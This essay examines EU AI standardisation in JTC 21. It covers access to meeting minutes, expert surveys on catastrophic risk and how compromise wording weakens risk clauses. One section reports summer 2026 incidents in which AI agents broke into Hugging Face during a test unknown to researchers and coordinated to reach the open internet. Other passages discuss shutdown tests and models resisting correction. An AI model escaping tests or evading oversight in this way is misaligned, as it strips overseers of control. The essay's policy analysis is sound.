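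The Commission's department for digital policy had already told CEO that it did not receive or hold the minutes. But in the same reply it mentioned that five AI Office officials can open JTC 21's folders on the platform. In January 2025 the Commission had told CEO that members upload minutes there after each meeting. Its position seems to be that officials can read the minutes without the Commission holding them as documents. This may be sound under the rules on access to documents, but it would not satisfy anyone who wants to know what happened in the meetings.

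The Commission also argued that *Public.Resource.Org* does not cover drafts, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and that minutes never become law. It said that releasing drafts or minutes would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also said that the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude the companies that build AI, whose knowledge the committee needs.

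In her letter of 30 April, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work, but that important issues about transparency remained. She pointed out that the court had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from the standards organisations.

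One of the Commission's points in February was that it had not cited any standard for the AI Act. That is no longer true, because it has since cited EN 18286. By the Commission's reasoning, the text of EN 18286 is part of EU law, but the discussions that produced it can stay closed.

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make sure that the organisations writing harmonised standards for AI work more transparently. The Ombudsman's request is not binding. One way for the Commission to act on it might be through the terms of its standardisation requests to CEN and CENELEC, which already require the two organisations to report every six months on how they have helped different interests take part.

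For catastrophic risk, minutes would be more useful than a list of affiliations. A list would show that a consultant advises banks, but not that she thinks an AI-assisted biological attack will never happen. CEO had asked for the minutes of Working Group 2, which is debating the scope of the risk management standard. The minutes would show whether anybody proposed including catastrophic harm and how the others replied. However, experts may be less willing to compromise in a meeting if their employers can read about it later.

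### Organisations concerned with catastrophic risk

Few organisations that focus on catastrophic risk take part in writing AI standards. The clearest example is SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on managing the risks of advanced AI. According to his OECD.AI profile, James Gealy, its head of standardisation, supports the work of JTC 21 and SC 42, particularly on the AI Act's risk management standard. Before moving into AI, he spent fifteen years in the space industry, where he worked on spacecraft testing and launch. AI Standards Lab, another small non-profit, drafts text for standards committees to reuse.

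ETUC did not list SaferAI among the partners and liaisons reporting to the Stavanger plenary, so Gealy presumably has his seat through a national body. Besides the four official stakeholder groups, the Commission names 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit as the civil society organisations active in JTC 21. They work on children's rights, equality and algorithm auditing, respectively. Even if ten experts in JTC 21 came from organisations focused on catastrophic risk, which is probably too high an estimate, they would be 5% of the committee.

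In his slides, Hallensleben lists "fundamental divergences" that JTC 21 has to bridge between safety and security specialists, EU and non-EU companies, providers and deployers of AI, large and small companies, and industry and civil society. He does not list a divergence over catastrophic risk. His list only gives examples, but the omission may mean that the people who worry about catastrophic risk are too few to form a recognisable camp.

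Non-profits may also have good reasons to stay away from JTC 21. The standards requested from it don't cover the most capable general-purpose models, which come under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, where the AI Office makes the decisions. A non-profit with one expert to spare could reasonably have that person work on the Code instead. But then nobody is left in JTC 21 to notice when a definition of risk leaves out severe harm, and other documents may later borrow that definition.

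An editor's post would give a small organisation more influence than an ordinary seat, but Gealy's profile does not mention one. Editors prepare the draft, propose answers to comments and put the group's decisions into words. They cannot widen the scope or keep a clause the group has rejected, and they have no say over how the national bodies vote.

Within those limits, the person who writes the first version has an advantage. If the biosecurity expert from our example were the editor, the first draft could include the clause on biological weapons, and the consultant would have to argue for removing it. She might still succeed, because the clause lacks an agreed test. But the other members would at least have read it, and an engineer with no firm view might rather improve the wording than reopen the question. An editor who pushed too hard would soon lose the group's trust, and an organisation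 with only one expert would have little time for other standards if that expert were the editor.

### The October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation. Eversheds Sutherland reports that the proposal aims to help small and medium-sized companies take part, increase transparency, and let people read certain standards cited in EU legislation for free. It would also set clearer deadlines and cut the average time to develop a standard from around six years to four.

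Shorter projects would make participation cheaper. The expert who gives one day a week would spend 180 working days on a standard instead of 270. But if the committee fits the same number of drafts and comments into four years, the expert will need more than a day a week, which a company with a team can manage more easily.

Free access would help people check what a finished standard leaves out, but by then it is too late to change the text. The participation measures that Eversheds Sutherland mentions are for small and medium-sized companies. A non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk would benefit from them only if the final law defines the beneficiaries more broadly.

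The proposal would also allow more use of alternative technical specifications. The AI Act already lets the Commission issue "common specifications", though it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so at that stage. If it did so more often, a seat in JTC 21 would carry less influence. Sceptics could no longer block a clause by refusing to agree to it in a working group, but everyone else's influence would depend on whom the Commission chose to consult.

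The European Parliament and the Council of the EU must now consider the proposal and can amend it. The current rules apply until they adopt a new law. Anjinho's request came seven weeks after the proposal, early enough for either institution to add provisions on minutes and affiliations.

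## Why participants discount catastrophic risk and what they want instead

An expert's employer is a poor guide to what the expert thinks about catastrophic risk, and nobody seems to have polled a standards committee on the subject. The closest substitutes are surveys of AI researchers and forecasters. The answers vary widely, partly because the surveys asked about different things.

### What the surveys found

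The longest-running survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth round, which AI Impacts sent in December 2024 to almost 20,000 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the responses. The survey asked researchers for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

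Respondents' estimates of the risk varied widely. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the answers of 1,321 researchers in the 2023 round ranged from 0% to 100%. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less.

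Other surveys asked about other outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts read each other's anonymous reasons and can then revise their ratings. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) covers a small poll by the news site Cybernews.

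| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, reported by Portfolio | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no time limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, May to June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | Median 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same experts | The same, by 2100 | Median 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
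| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm from AI's "dangerous capabilities", by late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Cybernews, reported by Playtech | 103 researchers, October 2026 | Self-improving AI is a major risk to humanity within five years | 30% very plausible, 8% not at all plausible |

One committee member could therefore correctly cite an expert estimate of 0.08% and another could cite 21.5%, for almost the same five years. The estimates probably differ mainly because the studies set different thresholds for a catastrophe. In Saeri and colleagues' study, a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count. Their figure is also a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up. A committee that adopted a definition like theirs would have an easier time with sceptics than one that required hundreds of millions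 of deaths.

### The probability is negligible

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate statements that sceptics often make. The results were:

- "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated": 43% agreed.
- "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about": 42% agreed.
- "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly": 35% agreed.

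People who agreed that the risks are overstated also tended to see future AI as a tool without goals of its own, which Field calls the "AI as a controllable tool" view. The risk estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

A tiny probability can still matter if the loss is large enough. If AI had a 0.01% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives. A clause that cut that risk by 1% of its value would save 8,000 lives in expectation, enough to justify substantial paperwork. But the 1% is an assumption. Nobody knows how much a given clause would reduce the risk, and a sceptic can fairly object that this kind of multiplication would support almost any requirement.

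We have a better reply to the controllable-tool view when the risk is misuse. That view is mainly an argument against loss of control, but with biological weapons the danger is a tool that does exactly what its user wants. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers what one thing worried them most. One respondent named bad actors and armed forces, and added "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". This person might well support our clause on biological weapons.

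Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Explaining such ideas to a committee might change some minds. But the survey can't show that unfamiliarity causes scepticism, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship.

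### Nobody can measure it

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for a probability of extinction at all. They argue that doing so "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty" and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that survey respondents analyse the risk carefully.

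Some people who take the danger seriously share part of this doubt. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

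AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by pointing out that it randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question. In 2023 the median answer to every version was 5% or 10%, so the result does not depend on one particular wording. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that wording still had some effect, with the share of respondents who gave at least 10% varying from 38% to 51%. Similar answers across versions also don't show that the estimates are accurate.

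However, a standard does not need an estimate of how likely catastrophe is. The clause on biological weapons is about what a model can do, and testers can at least begin to examine that before anything goes wrong.

Committees also work on other subjects that they cannot measure well. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge consider the acceptable level of residual algorithmic bias an ethical question beyond the technical expertise of standards bodies. Gornet concludes that standards bodies avoid such hard choices by keeping their texts general. A participant who wants to exclude catastrophic risk as unmeasurable but keep fairness therefore needs a further argument. They could argue that auditors can count biased decisions, while nobody can count extinctions. But this seems like a reason to test for the two differently, not to ignore catastrophic risk.

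### Present harms come first

According to Scientific American, critics say that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts society from regulating the risks "AI already poses", such as discrimination and threats to privacy and labour rights. Data from O'Donovan and colleagues seem to support this. They analysed responses from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, and only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, while 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers and researchers to work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

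The 3% is weaker evidence against catastrophic risk than it looks. Someone can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry most about their job. The category is also narrow, so a researcher who feared an AI-assisted epidemic might have written "malicious use" instead.

AI Impacts let respondents express concern about several scenarios. Portfolio reports that 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information, around 70% about dangerous groups getting hold of tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Many researchers evidently worry about both present and catastrophic harms.

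In a committee, though, work on catastrophic risk can literally distract from other harms. JTC 21's experts are overstretched, so time spent on loss of control leaves less for hiring software that rejects qualified women. Supporters of a clause on catastrophic risk can reduce this conflict by choosing provisions that address both kinds of harm. A duty to report serious incidents, for instance, would help a worker harmed by a faulty system as well as someone tracking dangerous behaviour in frontier models.

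### It belongs to governments or model developers

A company that builds hiring software with a model it bought did not train the model and may be unable to see how it works. Its expert can reasonably say that the developer should test whether the model can help with biological weapons and a government should decide what happens if the model fails.

In JTC 21, the structure of EU law supports this objection. Hallensleben, the committee's chair, places the requested standards at a "late stage of value chain" and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models at an early stage, and describes the two as "currently distinct".

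But this argument is about who should write the requirement and who should carry it out, and it does not show that standards bodies in general have no role. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to general-purpose AI developers and to a broad group of governance actors that included governments, regulators and standards bodies. We don't know how much of this responsibility was meant for standards bodies in particular. Still, a standard can put the duty on the developer and require the hiring company only to obtain the results.

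### Strict clauses cost money or favour rivals

People have little reason to use this argument openly in a committee whose purpose is safety. Hennessy and Mügge found that most of the policymakers, standard setters and lobbyists they approached would speak freely only off the record. Hallensleben, however, openly lists stakeholders who "put their own interests above the need to compromise" among the challenges for JTC 21.

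Few experts seem to regard safety work as a waste. Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that it "often slows important progress and wastes time". The 18 industry respondents agreed with this less than the academics did, although they were more inclined to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The industry group is small, so the difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that someone can doubt the risk and still accept reasonable precautions.

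The worry about rivals is partly justified. A frontier developer that already has a team testing for biological risks could meet our clause at little extra cost, while a smaller competitor would have to hire one. This gives the larger company a selfish reason to support a clause that may also be good for safety. The committee could apply the clause only to models above a certain level of capability, or let small developers use a shared testing service. If critics still reject the clause after such a change, cost was probably not their main reason.

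### Where the groups stand

Frontier developers are often the most explicit about the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects statements from their leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI has described superintelligence as probably the biggest danger to humanity's survival, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%.

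A company can believe catastrophic risk is real without agreeing to binding limits. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the stakes are well understood there, "but they are locked in a race to get there first", as International Business Times Australia reports. Such a company might support a law that also slowed all its competitors but oppose a strict voluntary standard, because the standard would slow only the firms that followed it. It might also prefer its own frontier safety framework, a published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards, because it can change the policy without asking a committee.

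Many critics of the focus on catastrophic risk doubt the risk or give it low priority, but want strict rules for AI companies.

The table shows where each group is likely to stand, though individual members will differ. The positions are inferred from each group's interests, except where they come from public statements by developers, critics and governments.

| Group | Likely view of catastrophic risk | What it probably wants from a standard |
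|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Leaders often accept it | Tests they already run and freedom to set their own thresholds |
| Firms that use AI, and their consultants | A matter for the model's developer | Short requirements that an auditor can check |
| Small firms | Mixed | Low costs and exemptions |
| Consumer, worker and rights groups | Often a distraction | Strict duties on bias, privacy and working conditions |
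| Non-profits focused on catastrophic risk | The main concern | Tests and release conditions for the most capable models |
| Governments | Divided | The Commission wants standards that fit the AI Act, while the Trump administration rejects "onerous" regulation |

A rights group and a biosecurity non-profit could therefore both vote for independent audits but disagree about what the auditors should look for. A frontier developer might agree with the non-profit about the hazard and with the consultants about when the standard should use "shall", which marks a requirement.

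This may be another reason why Hallensleben's list of "fundamental divergences" leaves out catastrophic risk. Disagreement about it cuts across the pairs he does list. Security specialists are used to thinking about attackers, so they may recognise the biological weapons problem more readily than safety specialists, who mostly deal with accidents. Loss of control, however, looks more like an accident. Providers and deployers can both accept the hazard but each expect the other to test for it. Large and small firms disagree over cost. The governments of non-EU companies may oppose strict rules, and civil society includes both SaferAI and organisations with very different priorities.

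Hallensleben also warns of "attempts to re-negotiate the AI Act through standards", but does not say who is making them. A company could do this by proposing a weak reading of a legal duty. A non-profit that asked JTC 21 to cover loss of control in frontier models could face the same accusation, because the Commission did not request that coverage. JTC 21 responds to such attempts by closely involving the AI Office, and with papers from the Commission's Joint Research Centre on controversial topics.

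An advocate can avoid the accusation by keeping proposals within the scope of the law. According to Hennessy and Mügge, the Commission's request covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A risk of mass death is plainly a risk to health. The Act also classifies AI used as a safety component in a city's water supply as high-risk. A clause on severe failures of such a system would be much easier to defend than one on superintelligence.

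### The AI agent incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers running it knowing. Other developers then reported similar incidents. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, adds that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. The article suggests that these months may be remembered as when the public began to fear an AI catastrophe.

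Some people in the industry spoke more openly afterwards. Amodei called for slower development and independent evaluation, and Altman told staff he was open to slowing down. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) covers a warning from a senior researcher who still works at Anthropic.

It is unclear whether the incidents changed anyone's position inside a standards body. The press accounts do not mention standards committees, and Hallensleben wrote his slides almost a year earlier. Mirror committee discussions are confidential, so a change of mind there would be hard to see from outside.

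The surveys cannot show a shift among researchers either. The Forecasting Research Institute finished collecting answers on 10 June, before the incidents, and AI Impacts finished much earlier. Cybernews ran its poll in October but has no earlier round to compare it with. Playtech reports that almost 40% of the 103 respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it.

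The incidents should make it harder to dismiss loss of control as pure speculation, because agents have already attacked a real company that their developer did not mean them to attack. A sceptic can still reply that OpenAI failed to secure a test, which is an ordinary security problem and far from mass death. But even this sceptic has a reason to support requirements on how developers isolate and monitor models during testing.

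### If Yann LeCun were across the table

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy, has suggested that people who want AI safety standards imagine negotiating with Yann LeCun and ask where they would disagree with him and why. The answers below assume only that LeCun puts the risk below 0.01% and broadly shares the controllable-tool view, and his actual answers might differ.

The negotiators could start with a clause that defines catastrophic risk. LeCun could agree to one, since defining a risk does not imply that it is likely. He might object to a note that gave loss of control as an example, because readers could take the example as the committee's endorsement.

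The next clause, on incidents, reads "The developer shall record every case in which a model acts outside the limits of a test." This should also be acceptable, because if LeCun is right, the records will contain little of importance and he can use them as evidence for his view.

A participant who believes that we can always turn AI off would find it awkward to oppose a clause on shutdown such as this one: "The developer shall be able to stop every running copy of the model and shall test this ability once a year." He should expect the test to be easy and cheap, so he could call it unnecessary but hardly a burden. The real dispute might be over models that anyone can download, because their developer can't stop copies on other people's computers.

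LeCun's doubts about AI with its own goals don't apply to our clause about biological weapons, but he might argue that a model adds little to what textbooks and search engines already offer. That is a factual claim, so he could accept a test that compares people who use the model with people who use only the internet. The two sides would then have to agree on how large a difference counts as "substantial help".

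Participants would probably struggle to agree on this requirement: "Before release, the developer shall assess whether the model would resist correction." LeCun could see it as an expensive search for something that does not exist. He might accept it as a recommendation, or as the subject of a Technical Report.

The last clause, "The developer shall not release a model that fails this assessment," is the hardest. Suppose the test catches every dangerous model but also wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. If LeCun thinks one model in 10,000 is dangerous, he expects about 500 false alarms for every dangerous model caught. A negotiator who thinks one in ten is dangerous expects 69% of the models that fail to be dangerous. Both can accept the test and its results and still disagree about whether to stop a release. If the test wrongly failed only one safe model in 10,000, about half of the models that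 failed would be dangerous even by LeCun's estimate, and he would have a much weaker case against the clause.

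## What disagreement does to the wording of a standard

People who disagree about when a developer should stop a release can usually still agree on a provision about releases by changing which products it covers, what it counts as a risk or how much it requires. A sceptic can then approve the text without conceding that the danger is real, but an auditor usually has less to check.

### How drafters settle a dispute

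The simplest compromise is to narrow the standard's scope. If it covers only software for sorting job applications, nobody needs to discuss biological weapons. A single adjective, such as "measurable", can have the same effect. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework covered a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI chose these criteria for itself, but if a committee adopted them, a member who believes that nobody can measure catastrophic risk could argue that the whole subject was out of scope.

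A group can also weaken the verb. Changing "shall" to "should" makes a clause optional, and "shall consider" is almost as weak. A clause saying that a developer "shall consider whether to test for dangerous capabilities" is formally a requirement, but the developer can satisfy it with one line in the minutes of a meeting, even if the meeting decided against testing.

Drafters can also move the disputed text to an informative annex, which contains explanations or examples that nobody has to follow to claim conformity. The text's supporters can still point to it in the published document. The draft European risk management standard, prEN 18228, puts its examples of hazards and harms in such an annex, according to CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A developer could find an example that fits its own model and leave it out of its analysis without breaching the annex. The omission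 might still breach the clause on identifying hazards, but the auditor would have to show that without relying on the annex.

Groups often require a process because they cannot agree on a result. Standards for some other products do specify results. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the European Commission's specifications for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. The specifications set the number of experiments, who should administer the test, what to measure and the thresholds for acceptance. AI standards have little like this, partly for technical reasons. Engineers cannot break most machine-learning systems into simple components and check each one, as they can with conventional software. They rely on tests of the whole system instead, which makes it hard to anticipate what it will do in a new situation.

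Finally, a group can agree on how to measure something and let each organisation decide what level is acceptable. IEEE 7001, a standard on transparency, defines five measurable tiers. But as Pouget and Zuhdi point out, it does not link the tiers to a risk assessment, so a company gets little guidance on which one it needs.

None of these compromises proves that a committee was divided over catastrophic risk. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the people writing standards at CEN and CENELEC are reluctant to set thresholds for fundamental rights because they feel they lack the expertise and authority. ANEC, the consumer organisation, agrees that such decisions belong in the democratic process. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also leaves acceptable risk levels to the manufacturer, even though nobody doubts that a faulty device can kill. So when an AI standard has no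 threshold, we can't assume that sceptics removed it, even though they benefit from its absence.

### Two definitions of risk

The definition of risk may matter more than any single clause, because every later step depends on it. ISO 31000, the general standard on managing risk, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to address safety in standards, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the ISO 31000 definition includes opportunities as well as losses. It gives priority to Guide 51 for frontier AI because the guide focuses on protecting people.

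Suppose a developer worth €10 billion thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that its model will help someone kill 10 million people. If its objective is to protect the value of the company, the most it can lose is €10 billion, so the expected loss from the catastrophe is €100,000 a year. A data leak that would cost €5 million and has a 10% chance of happening each year has an expected loss of €500,000 a year, which makes it five times as serious as the catastrophe by this measure.

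Under Guide 51, the same catastrophe comes to 100 expected deaths a year, and the leak to none.

A company following ISO 31000 need not reason like the developer in the example. It can adopt the objective that its products kill nobody, and the standard directs it to consider effects on communities and vulnerable people. But the company chooses its own objectives, and some of the accompanying techniques also deal with its own survival. Risk-bearing capacity, for example, estimates how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. An event that killed 10,000 people might be as certain to bankrupt the developer as one that killed 10 million, and the two would then count the same by that measure.

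Guide 51 includes harm to outsiders in the risk calculation, but the matrices that companies often use to sort risks by severity and likelihood can still hide a catastrophe. In Pouget and Zuhdi's example, the highest of three severity levels is "serious injury, permanent impairment or death", and the lowest of three likelihood levels covers anything rare or remote. A heart monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one patient would go in the same box as the developer's model, although the model's expected death toll is 100,000 times higher.

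A committee could fix this by adding severity levels, such as one for more than 1,000 deaths and one for more than a million. A sceptic should find it easy to accept a level with nothing listed under it.

Many frontier developers use a third approach, marginal risk, which is the difference a model makes to risk compared with a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers compare a model with what people can do unaided, and others with the company's previous model or competitors' models. If each model raises the risk by 10% compared with the previous one, every release looks like a small step, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Marginal risk can still help persuade a sceptic who thinks textbooks offer as much as a model does, provided the standard sets a fixed baseline.

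### One clause in three wordings

Suppose a working group wants a clause on testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons. It is considering these wordings:

- Fixed limit: "Before release, the developer shall run the test in Annex A and shall not release a model that scores above 20%."
- Own limit: "Before release, the developer shall set a limit for dangerous capabilities, test the model and record whether it exceeds the limit."
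- Recommendation: "Before release, the developer should test the model for dangerous capabilities."

The table shows whether an auditor could fail a developer that released its model in each of these situations.

| What the developer did | Fixed limit | Own limit | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran no test | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Scored 35% on the Annex A test, with its own limit at 50% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
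| Scored 35% on the Annex A test, with its own limit at 30%, and recorded this | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Scored 10% on the Annex A test but never set a limit | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Scored 10% on an easier test of its own, with its own limit at 30% | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The developer in the third row releases a model that it knows is above its limit, but still conforms to the "own limit" wording because that wording only requires a record. The group could prevent this by adding "and shall not release a model that exceeds the limit". A developer that expected a poor result might then choose a high limit, so the group should also require it to set the limit before testing and explain its choice. The auditor could then fail a developer for releasing a model above its own limit, changing the limit after seeing the result or not explaining the limit, but not for setting the limit at 50%.

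In the fourth row, a developer gets into trouble over missing paperwork even though its model passed the test. Critics of process requirements can fairly object to cases like this.

The fixed limit is the strictest wording, but it is only as good as its test, and it is uncertain whether any test can justify a figure like 20%. The "own limit" wording at least lets a conscientious developer use a better test as soon as one exists, so someone who takes catastrophic risk very seriously could prefer it.

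### What the developers' own frameworks add

Frontier developers have already answered these questions in their own frontier safety frameworks, which no committee has to approve. Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with risk management standards, mainly ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and ISO 14971.

| Subject | Frontier safety frameworks | Risk management standards |
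|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Name specific dangerous capabilities and the safeguards or decisions they trigger, mostly in words rather than numbers | Tell the organisation to set criteria based on consequences and likelihood |
| Justification | Rarely explain why a threshold is where it is | Expect reasons for the criteria and the chosen safeguards |
| Incident reporting | Some set up channels or procedures for it | The general standards and Guide 51 do not address it explicitly |
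| Outside assessment | Most involve outside experts, and OpenAI's mentions third-party evaluations | Rarely include it |

The frameworks are more specific than ISO 31000 about what should happen. Meta's framework, for instance, linked its risk thresholds to three decisions: stop development, do not release, or release. ISO 31000 allows a much wider range of responses, including doing nothing further.

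Standards in industries with a long safety record are better than AI standards at connecting a threshold to harm, and they often do so with a number. In aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. In the British nuclear industry, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An AI capability threshold describes only what a model can do, not how likely anyone is to misuse it or how many people might die. It is also unclear whether a "high" level for cyberattacks carries the same risk as a "high" level for biology.

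Anthropic gave one of the most explicit justifications of the five companies, but it explained only that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials.

The standards are also stricter about reusing old results. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer can reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating what difference the changes make. Meta and Anthropic used comparisons with earlier or similar models to decide which tests to run or how thorough to make them. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the developers checked the differences in the same way. Such checks matter if a small update gives a model a new capability.

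The comparison covers published policies, so a company may do more internally than its framework states. Several of its 23 authors work for organisations involved in standards, including SaferAI, AI Standards Lab and the Standards Council of Canada, which may incline them to see standards as part of the solution. Still, their findings suggest that a committee could take the list of capabilities and the decisions from the frameworks, and combine them with the expectation, already in the standards, that developers give reasons and explain the link to harm. Frontier developers would find it awkward to reject thresholds they have published. If a consultant who doubts the hazard objected that her clients don't build such models, the scope could exempt those clients.

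### What four AI standards require

Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its new model could help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen. The developer wants to follow the main AI standards.

ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, requires a developer to determine its role, such as provider or producer, and set objectives. Ziosi and colleagues report that the objectives it lists range from accountability and transparency to having enough AI expertise. The standard also requires an assessment of the possible consequences for individuals and societies, so a developer that skipped this assessment would have a problem at its audit. But if the developer carries out the assessment, finds a danger and releases the model under its own procedures, the auditor has no threshold against which to judge the release.

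ISO/IEC 23894 gives more detailed advice about risk. Organisations should consider how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to keep measurements consistent and how several risks might combine or follow one another. They should also review public information about comparable systems, which could alert the developer to a problem that a competitor has already found. This advice would help a company that is already worried, but because the document is guidance, an auditor could not fail a company that ignored it.

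EN 18286, now a harmonised standard for quality management, uses "quality" in a narrow sense. According to the October 2025 draft in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), quality can be understood as compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers. The draft has clauses on management responsibility, supply chains, monitoring after sale, nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement) and serious incidents, so it covers incident reporting, which the general risk standards leave out. But it cannot make pathogens a quality problem unless the Act already gives the provider a duty that covers them. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption of conformity also extends only to Article 17 of the Act, on quality management.

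The incident clause is also limited, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has already happened, such as a death, an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. If a model breaks out of a test and the developer stops it in time, there may be nothing to report.

The draft standard prEN 18228, on risk management, would help outsiders most. CEN and CENELEC submitted it for public enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* lists 30 March 2027 as its planned publication date. The German consultation closed on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), so the wording could still change.

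The draft adopts Guide 51's definition of risk and states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". This excludes reasoning that ranks a data leak above 10 million deaths because the leak is worse for the organization. The draft defines harm as damage to the health of people or groups, or interference with their fundamental rights. The provider has to analyse foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and a note adds that such misuse can be intentional, so the analysis could cover a user who asks for help with a pathogen. The draft also has clauses on a test plan, a file of records, the risk that remains after safeguards and what to do with information collected after sale.

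Under the draft's requirements, an auditor could fail a developer for having no test plan or for leaving an obvious misuse out of its analysis. The draft is much weaker on which risks are acceptable. Providers have to set objective criteria for this, but they choose the levels themselves. One developer might accept a 1 in 10 million chance per year of contributing to 10 million deaths, which is one expected death a year. Another might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is 10,000 expected deaths a year. The draft defines acceptable risk by reference to "the current values of society", so an auditor could argue that the second figure is far too high, but the draft contains no number to support that argument.

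Two other definitions could let a developer do less than the frontier frameworks expect. The provider must consider the "state of the art", which a note describes as generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. Many tests for dangerous capabilities are recent, so a reluctant developer could argue that they don't yet qualify. Under the draft, a system is also analysed in relation to its intended purpose. This works for software that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and Ziosi and colleagues find it unclear how its developer should define the context of use.

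No heading in either European draft mentions testing by outsiders. The European standards seem to have moved less on this subject than on the other three in the comparison with frontier frameworks.

### Are process standards empty?

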